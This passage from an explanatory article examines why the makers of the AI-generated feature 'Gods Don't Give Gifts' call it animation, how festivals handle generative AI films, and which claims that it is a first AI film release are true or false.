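Some animation institutions now avoid the problem of definition by basing their rules on the technology used. Lang's *Manchester Animation Festival Bans GenAI Films, Awards ‘In Waves’* (2026) reports that the British festival will exclude generative AI films from its 2027 call for entries. That rule is easier to apply than a definition of movement, at least to films like London's, but a hand-drawn film with one generated background would be a harder case.

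### Why Saatchi calls it animation

Saatchi gives mostly commercial reasons for the label. According to Inquisitr, citing an interview in The Hollywood Reporter, the team presents the film to cinemas as animation because that feels more natural there and because the team's first aim is to make cinema owners comfortable. "So we're calling it animation," Saatchi said.

This candid answer doesn't show that the label is wrong. A cinema owner has to call the film something, and "live action" would be worse, since nobody filmed the actors. "Animation" at least lets people know that the characters aren't real, but it could also mislead them, because many people will expect animation to look drawn or modelled, and London's faces and slums look nearly photographic. TheWrap put "animated film" in quotation marks in the subheading of Cheng's article, nearly three weeks before the Academy's list came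 out.

The answer may still complicate an appeal, because the Academy asks whether people created the movement, and Saatchi has told a trade paper that he uses the word to reassure exhibitors. He could also sincerely believe that people created the movement, but only that argument would help him with the committee.

London says he doesn't want to hide the AI, but he complained to The Hollywood Reporter that once you mention it, "it sucks all the air out of the room". Calling the film animation gives exhibitors something else to talk about.

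### Whether it is the first

Reporters have made several versions of the claim that the film is a first, and some are wrong:

- **The first film with AI-generated visuals.** Camp's opening sentence makes this claim. It is false, because Higgsfield had shown *Hell Grind* in Cannes in May.
- **The first AI film to screen in US cinemas.** This is the claim in Stereogum's headline. It is false if one-off screenings and shorts count. *Our T2 Remake*, a feature-length *Terminator 2* parody that about 50 artists made with AI tools, premiered at the Nuart in Los Angeles in March 2024. In August 2025 IMAX showed ten shorts from an AI film festival at ten of its US cinemas.
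- **The first AI-generated film with a US theatrical release.** Cheng's version is probably true if it means a feature with an ordinary run of paid screenings.

*Hell Grind* is the most obvious other candidate for that last title, but there seems to be no report of a run in US cinemas. A private or promotional screening there wouldn't qualify it.

It is hard to be certain, because anyone with enough money can rent a small cinema for a week and show an obscure AI feature without attracting any press. The Hollywood Reporter, as quoted by Inquisitr, wrote that London's film is the first major one "as far as anyone can tell".

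CBS News called the opening the "first-ever major theatrical release" of a fully AI feature, without limiting the claim to the United States. Whether the claim holds worldwide depends partly on films such as *Love You*, a Kannada-language feature that Indian censors certified in 2025. Its makers also described it as entirely AI-generated.

"Major" makes the claim safer by excluding small releases and special events, but it fits the December opening badly because few people could buy a ticket. The film opened for a seven-day run at Laemmle's NoHo 7, a cinema in North Hollywood. The advertising campaign was large, however, and Cartoon Contender describes the film's R rating as the first rating the US film industry's board has given an AI film.

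The word would fit the January release better. Inquisitr reports that some big cinema chains have said they will play the film, but it doesn't name them or give a number of screens. Until then, the most defensible claim is that *Gods Don't Give Gifts* is probably the first feature made entirely of AI-generated images to have a regular commercial run in a US cinema.
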